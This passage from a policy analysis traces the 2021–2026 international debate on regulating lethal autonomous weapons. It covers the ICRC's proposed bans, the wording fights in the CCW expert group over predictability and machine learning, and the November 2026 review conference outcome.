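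Some governments argue that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian harm. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the next CCW review conference, Russia said that these weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce negative effects under IHL, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia offered no figures, and it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions.

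The ICRC replied to claims of this kind in 2021 by arguing that people are responsible for attacks either way, so the right comparison is between people using weapons against targets they have chosen and people using weapons against targets they have not. It concluded that autonomous weapons make the effects of an attack harder to anticipate and limit, and that they reduce precision because the user knows less about the target, time and place.

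The new comparison is fair, but it does not show which option kills fewer civilians. A weapon could have less information about the wider situation than a pilot and still hit the right vehicle more often. The ICRC gave no casualty figures either. Its stronger reply is that limits on autonomous weapons would not stop armies from using new technology to improve precision. The same software that might recognise a school bus could warn a human operator not to fire. Even if autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths on average, each attack would still have to be lawful.

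### Would freezing and retesting answer the concern?

A government could accept Davison's whole argument about weapons that learn during an attack and still see no need to ban machine learning. It would freeze each model, test it, and retest it after every change. This answers the objection that the weapon in use differs from the one reviewers approved. How far it answers the other objections depends on whether the tests are realistic and whether armies still test thoroughly when they are in a hurry.

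The United States has a detailed policy of this kind. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, includes guidelines meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described its procedures as ensuring that weapons function as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow people to stop them.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and to review it every year after that, to keep pace with the rapid development of AI, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. In a letter to the defence secretary that month, Gallego asked what would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The deadline fell in early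 September, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon met it.

Retesting is also harder to rely on as an international safeguard while governments disagree about when it is necessary. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 meeting, France said the subjects still missing from the experts' agreed text included the legal review of modified systems and limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters. The United States said the experts had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

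## How did the argument become a proposed ban, and what have governments done with it?

In March 2021 Davison was still describing controls on autonomous weapons and had not mentioned a ban on those that learn. On 12 May that year the ICRC published a position that would ban many of them. It recommended that governments adopt binding rules with three parts:

1. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used" so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
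2. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
3. Limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering what they may attack, where, for how long and on what scale, whether civilians may be present, and how people supervise them and switch them off.

The limits largely follow what armies were already doing. The ban on targeting people would have affected few existing weapons, because the ICRC knew of none in use against people except mines.

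Until 2021 the ICRC had left open whether the limits it sought should be binding. That year it backed a treaty. It also welcomed weaker measures alongside the treaty, such as a political declaration, technical standards for testing, or national moratoria on developing or buying these weapons.

It is unclear how much of this was Davison's doing. The ICRC's position has no named author, but it lists him as a co-author of the 2020 report with SIPRI, one of the studies behind its recommendations. He probably influenced the proposed ban, since he had represented the ICRC in the UN talks for years and had argued since 2017 that learning weapons would be unpredictable. But nothing in the record shows that he proposed or drafted it.

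### Why write a treaty about something already unlawful?

The ICRC says IHL already forbids weapons that are unpredictable in this sense. It still wants a treaty to ban them explicitly, because it thinks a treaty should clarify how existing law limits autonomous weapons and supplement that law where it falls short. The ban on unpredictable weapons mostly clarifies existing law, while the ban on targeting people goes further because it rests partly on an ethical objection to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software.

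Clarification is useful because Schmitt and others read the existing rule more narrowly than the ICRC does. Two navies could review the same learning weapon, reach opposite conclusions and each claim that its legal review was proper. At the United Nations meeting in September 2026 that prepared for the CCW's review conference, Austria said governments needed legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

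Russia and the United States have opposed a binding treaty, arguing that existing law is enough. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. The United States is willing to spell out how existing rules apply, and wants governments to voluntarily share information about their own practice.

The ICRC's legal argument somewhat helps opponents of a new ban, since the more firmly the ICRC insists that IHL already prohibits unpredictable weapons, the less a ban seems to add. But existing law is enough only if governments agree on what it requires. At the same September meeting, the US delegation itself said the experts needed more time to discuss how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons.

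Writing the rule down also carries a risk for the ICRC's side, because if governments agree on a weak version, some may later treat it as the whole rule. Switzerland, which wants a binding treaty, had this risk in mind on 3 September 2026. It said it would judge the draft partly by whether it preserved existing obligations without weakening, qualifying or interpreting them, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

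### From "predicted and explained" to "anticipated and limited"

Governments worked on the wording in the Group of Governmental Experts, a CCW body. In 2023 they asked it to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised during the talks. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements.

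The drafts dealt with unpredictability partly through four qualities that a weapon should have. A speaker from Nottingham University offered the group definitions of them in September 2026. Reliability is the probability that the weapon functions correctly. Predictability is the ability to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Traceability means recording its inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them later, and explainability means that people can understand them. The four came and went:

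| Text | Qualities it included |
|---|---|
| Rolling text, 12 May 2025 | All four, for the weapon's effects |
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | None |
| Draft report, July 2026 | All four, for the weapon's operation and functioning |
| Revised draft report, 3 September 2026 | Predictability, reliability and traceability |
| Adopted report, September 2026 | None |

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) also prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if, in the circumstances, its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".

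The rule has a similar purpose to the ICRC's ban but is narrower. It covers use but not design. It also depends on the circumstances, so a weapon that is unlawful in a town could still be lawful at sea, which fits Schmitt's reading better than the ICRC's. It does not require anyone to be able to explain the weapon, so it would allow the naval officer's attack with a black-box weapon in a sea containing only enemy warships.

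Another paragraph of the December text came closer to banning types of weapon. It said states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL, except the few they need for training and countermeasures.

Only one clause of the draft mentioned machine learning. Under it, governments should ensure that autonomous weapons cannot significantly modify their mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This refers to learning during use, which is Davison's clearest case. But "should" makes the clause a recommendation, and the draft did not define its main terms. "Mission parameters" might mean only a commander's instructions, such as to attack tanks in one valley until noon. A weapon could follow those instructions while learning to classify farm lorries as tanks.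 The clause covers the danger Davison describes only if "mission parameters" also includes the target profile and the software that applies it.

"Significantly" is no clearer, because many small changes can add up to a large one. The chair later used "material" throughout the text because he found words such as "substantially" ambiguous, but a material change is just as hard to measure.

In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked for the four qualities to be restored, arguing that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without them. The July draft restored them in paragraph 39(c) and kept the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, now as paragraph 32. Because the qualities now applied to how the weapon functions, the officer's black-box weapon would have complied with paragraph 32 but not with 39(c).

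In August the ICRC urged governments to keep both paragraphs. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argued that together they put into practice the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people, and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and not civilian vehicles that an army has borrowed. It did not ask for a separate ban on unpredictable weapons, although it had put that ban first in 2021.

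The ICRC may still have wanted the ban on unpredictable weapons. Its working paper refers readers to the position paper, which still recommends the ban, and treats the draft as a basis for negotiations rather than a finished treaty. The ICRC also said it wanted its additions to keep the text from merely restating IHL. Because it believes IHL already forbids unpredictable weapons, the ban was the easiest of its proposals to leave to the existing paragraphs. But without the ban, its demands about how engineers build a weapon rested largely on paragraph 39(c), and governments removed that paragraph's four qualities within weeks.

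### The last week of drafting

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transfer. Some governments would not accept "shall", which they considered treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. The draft also no longer mentioned explainability in paragraph 39(c).

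That afternoon, governments discussed the remaining qualities. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably". Pakistan replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability, but that a weapon has to be predictable if anyone is to anticipate its effects. Switzerland asked how a state could assess collateral damage without being able to predict what its weapon would do. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also defended the remaining qualities.

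Türkiye and Pakistan held similar positions. The ICRC asks only for reasonable certainty, so a qualifier would have weakened its argument only slightly. The United States, however, preferred to delete 39(c), saying it had a fundamental concern about some of the terminology and that the concepts needed much more work. Israel agreed, because it was unclear what standards the words set or how they related to compliance with IHL.

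This objection has some force when applied to traceability. The rules on attacks concern where force is directed and what harm it does, and they do not mention keeping records of a machine's behaviour, though investigators would need such records. The objection is much weaker when applied to predictability, because paragraph 32 already tied the lawfulness of an attack to whether its effects could be anticipated, and nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects unless the weapon is at least fairly predictable.

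Russia objected to the words "it is prohibited" in paragraph 32 and the neighbouring paragraphs. It preferred "must not be used", which it presented as a change of style. Norway accepted that the two phrases mean more or less the same, but it wanted a clear prohibition, as did Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru. They hoped for an instrument that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others, and they thought "prohibited" expressed that better. The United States said it had technical concerns about paragraph 32 and asked what was insufficient about the language governments had agreed earlier. It also rejected a clause on reviewing modified weapons, which would have been the main check on software that engineers retrain after its first approval.

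The group adopted its report by consensus. The official date is 4 September, but the chair had stopped the clock, and Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended early on the 5th. Human Rights Watch also says that the final version removed the references to all four qualities, to design and development, and to ethical considerations, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

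Losing "design and development" hurts the ICRC's argument as much as losing the four qualities, because commanders can use only the weapons engineers give them. If no rule requires engineers to make a weapon predictable, the commander is left to discover that it is unpredictable, possibly during a war.

It is unclear from governments' statements whether the prohibition in paragraph 32 survived. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those worded with "must", according to that day's United Nations transcript, which suggests that "prohibited" had been replaced, as Russia wanted. But the numbering had changed since the day before, so the new paragraph 32 may have been a different rule, such as the one against attacking civilians. France said afterwards that the report contains clear prohibitions, but did not list them. The chair said that the report's measures for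 reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Some version of the idea therefore remains in the report, though perhaps not as a ban.

The statements conflict on whether the machine-learning clause survived. Türkiye stated that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters already authorised by a human, including for self-protection and navigation. A clause on mission parameters must therefore still have been in the text that afternoon. Yet the following week France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the missing subjects. Either governments cut the clause in the final hours, or what survived was too weak to satisfy France. Türkiye's reading would have narrowed the clause in any case, because a weapon that learns what threatens it could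 start firing at new kinds of object in self-protection and still be within its authorised parameters.

The group did agree, for the first time, on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Aurel Sari quotes the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack targets without an operator stepping in, and do so "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair explained that a weapon counts if people have set only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them, but not if people have picked out a particular group themselves, such as one enemy formation. This is close to Davison's test of whether a person chooses the specific target. Sari considers the wording a mixed success. He argues that when a network of sensors and software feeds several weapons,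 people may not be able to determine in advance which parts belong to the autonomous weapon.

None of these elements is binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations, and it said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### The November mandate

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus.

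At the preparatory meeting, Austria and South Africa had called for a mandate to negotiate, and Austria warned that more discussion alone would solve nothing. Switzerland was open to combining binding and political commitments. France said the mandate could be for negotiations but was ready to accept whatever everyone could agree on. India wanted more time to deliberate and did not want governments to stigmatise the technology, while Russia wanted the experts' group to remain a forum for discussions. The United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on particular legal and technical questions, but did not say what the mandate should be called.

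After five days of talks and hours of overnight bargaining, the conference chair, Julien Thöni, announced that governments would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, but they left open whether it will be legally binding. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding instrument, and that Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

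The instrument could therefore become a treaty that includes the ICRC's bans, or a political declaration that repeats existing law. As long as the drafting stays in the CCW, any ban on unpredictable weapons needs the consent of the governments that wanted paragraph 39(c) deleted.

Countries could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW without needing consensus among its members. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the conference could not agree to negotiate, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Governments banned anti-personnel mines through a separate treaty in 1997, after the CCW had only restricted them. Russia, China and the United States never joined that ban, and some European countries have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. Even South Africa, which wants binding rules, argued in September against moving the talks out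 of the CCW.
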